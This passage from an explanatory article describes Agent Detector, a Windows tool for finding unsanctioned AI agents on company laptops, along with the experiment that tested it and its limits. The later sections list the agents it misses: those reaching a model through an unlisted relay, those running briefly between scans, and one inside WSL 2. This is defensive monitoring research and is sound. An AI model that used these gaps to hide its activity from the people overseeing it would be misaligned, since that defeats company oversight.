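| Timing and volume of traffic | One model or agent from another | Little evidence about agents compared with ordinary automation |
| Remote service | Programs that use a known model service from those that don't | Includes chat programs and omits unknown relays |
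| Software name | Known products from other software | Omits home-made scripts and some renamed programs |
| Text of messages | Prompts from other requests | Requires access to what employees write |

A company also needs to know an agent's identity to tell whether the agent is unsanctioned. That depends on what the company has approved, which the agent's behaviour can't show.

### How Agent Detector combines the evidence

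Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program for Windows, to combine behaviour with identity. A scan works as follows:

1. It lists the running processes and their open connections. For each connection, Windows gives the process and the remote address, but not the name of the service.
2. It tries to match the address to a known model service. Anthropic's dedicated address range gives a direct match. For other providers, the software usually needs the DNS cache, a temporary record of the names that the computer has looked up and their addresses. It ignores connections from browsers.
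3. It marks the matched processes as connected to a model. It also looks for programs using a model on the same computer, and for settings that send requests to an unlisted relay.
4. It looks for a command shell or script interpreter among the programs that a marked process has started, and the programs that those have started. If it finds one, it reports a probable agent with medium confidence.
5. It adds MCP servers, automated browsers, installed software, configuration and history, and combines the evidence into one finding for each tool and user.

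A connection to Anthropic's address range is enough for a medium-confidence finding, even without a shell. A match through the DNS cache gives only low confidence, because unrelated websites may share the address. Low-confidence findings don't trigger a notice to the employee, so an agent whose provider is matched only through the DNS cache usually goes unnoticed unless there is also a shell.

The fourth step tests whether a program contacts a model and starts a shell or interpreter, but not whether the model chooses the actions. Agent Detector would probably flag a script that uses a model to translate product descriptions and then always runs the same shell command to copy the file, although the model never decides what happens next. Conversely, the fourth step would miss the clerk's reminder script, because it sends email from within Python and starts no shell.

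### The experiment

Canale and Soulis tested the software on one Windows laptop with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that were not agents, and nine harmless workloads. Most of the agents contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to an open shell. These agents never received an answer from a model. Other agents covered harder cases, including a local model, an agent-controlled browser, the renamed runtime and an agent that closed its connection between calls.

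Three of the nine harmless workloads were behavioural twins, which ran the agents' scripts but contacted PyPI, the npm registry or Microsoft Graph (the interface to Microsoft's business services). Five were ordinary development tasks, such as downloading or building software. The last repeatedly ran the version-control program git in a shell that had inherited a setting containing a model service's address.

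Each test lasted about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. The researchers ran the full set five times as a standard user and five times as an administrator. They compared Agent Detector with a list of program names and two behavioural rules. The narrow rule flagged any script interpreter that had started a shell and had an outside connection on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The broad rule applied the same test to every kind of program.

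| Method | Agents found, standard user | Agents found, administrator | Harmless workloads flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program names | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

An agent counts as found in the table if the method caught it in most of the five runs. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and npm install. They missed the agent with a local model, which had no outside connection on port 443, and the one that used a browser instead of a shell. On the laptop itself, the broad rule also flagged the VS Code editor and the Windows Explorer file manager.

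Agent Detector flagged none of the nine harmless workloads, but it flagged all three AI components: a process with model-running software loaded, a standalone MCP server, and a program that called a model without any tools. The researchers scored these three separately because a company may want to know about them. If a company wanted alerts only about agents, they would count as false alarms, and precision would fall from 100% to 80%.

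Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their scoring was also generous because it counted evidence of AI use as detecting an agent. Ten of the 12 agents triggered the combined rule. The software found the intermittent agent only through its connection to Anthropic, the same evidence it would have for a chat program. For the browser agent, it had signs of an automated browser as well as the connection.

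### Why the moment of the scan matters

Agent Detector caught two of the 12 agents in only three of the five standard-user runs. One of the two used OpenAI's API, which Agent Detector could recognise only while the API's domain name was in the DNS cache. OpenAI's entries last at most 60 seconds, and sometimes they had expired by the first scan, even though it ran less than nine seconds after the agent started.

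The other was the intermittent agent, which made a call every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Agent Detector missed it in every administrator run because of timing, not administrator rights. The scans and the calls both followed regular schedules, and a difference of up to a second in the timing of the third scan determined whether the connection was still open.

To remove this effect, Canale and Soulis scanned the same agent 40 times at random intervals. Agent Detector reported it in 15 scans, or 38%. The combined rule worked in only 4 scans, because it required the connection and a short-lived shell to be present at the same moment.

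In normal use, the software scans once an hour. Suppose the agent works for an hour each day, so that one scan falls at a random moment while it is working. If that scan has a 62.5% chance of missing the agent, the chance of finding it at least once over five days is 1 − 0.625⁵, or about 90%. If the agent used a provider without a dedicated range, the software would need to detect a shell as well, and the chance would be at most about 41%. The software would never detect an agent that always finished its work between scans.

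Another test kept connections open to four providers that share their addresses with other services. No scan could identify the providers after 295 seconds, although all the connections stayed open for six minutes. If an agent holds such a connection for an hour, an hourly scan therefore has at most about a one in 12 chance of identifying the provider.

### The agents it missed

Canale and Soulis also tested three agents that they expected to be difficult and left out of the main score. Agent Detector missed all of them:

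- One reached its model through a relay whose address was written in the script and absent from the catalogue.
- One ran for five seconds and had stopped before the scan.
- One ran in the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL 2), which runs Linux programs in a virtual machine.

With these included, Agent Detector found 12 of 15 agents in most standard-user runs. Administrator rights did not help it detect the five-second agent. Windows recorded that python.exe had run, but nothing to show that the script was an agent.

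Agent Detector's most revealing miss is the relay agent, because the twin argument applies to this tool too. If two scripts start the same shell and contact different unfamiliar domains, the software treats them alike, even if one domain leads to a model. A longer catalogue would reduce this problem. Both behavioural rules caught the relay agent, but they would also have flagged its harmless twin. The telemetry rule described earlier might catch the five-second agent, but detecting the one in WSL 2 would require monitoring inside the virtual machine or on the network.

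### How much the test proves

The test shows convincingly that the behavioural rules can't separate an agent from a twin, and the false alarms about npm install and VS Code show that the problem extends to common software. The test provides little evidence about better behavioural detectors, because the synthetic agents never received a streamed answer and so lacked the features most likely to distinguish a real agent.

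The perfect score for Agent Detector is much weaker evidence because Canale and Soulis changed the software after seeing some of the test results. An early version flagged the git workload as an agent. The next version fixed that but missed all four agents whose providers shared addresses with other services, and a further correction allowed it to detect them. The final results show that the corrections worked, but these five cases no longer test how the software handles something new. Without them, the score is 8 of 8 agents found and 0 of 8 harmless workloads flagged.

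Small numbers limit even a perfect result. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in nine independent workloads is (1 − *f*)⁹. A 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so the upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.025^(1/9) ≈ 0.34.

Zero false alarms in nine workloads is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 34%. Running each workload five times doesn't give 45 independent tests, because the repetitions use the same programs on the same computer. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 370 different workloads without a false alarm. Agents are probably rare among the programs on a company's laptops, so even a false-alarm rate of a few per cent could make most alerts false.

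The calculation also assumes that the nine workloads are a random sample of harmless software, but the researchers chose them. None combined a real call to a model with a fixed series of shell commands, as the translation script does, and few used the shared addresses that model providers use. A build tool that started a shell and contacted an unrelated website at one of those addresses could look like an agent if someone had just looked up a model service there.

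Agent Detector also found the eight real AI tools or leftover traces that the researchers expected on the laptop. After a correction to its catalogue, it correctly left out a ninth tool that was not installed. These results are useful evidence about known products, but the list of expected results came from a script that read similar sources, so the script and Agent Detector could have missed the same items.

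There appears to be no independent test of Agent Detector and no published reply to the twin argument. The code, catalogue and test programs are public, so another team could repeat the experiment on other computers. Canale and Soulis suggest that a silent trial, like the first phase described earlier, could also measure how common unsanctioned agents are. To test the twin argument, researchers would also have to record real agents and real automation at work, then give a behavioural detector the timing and volume data that the two simple rules did not use.
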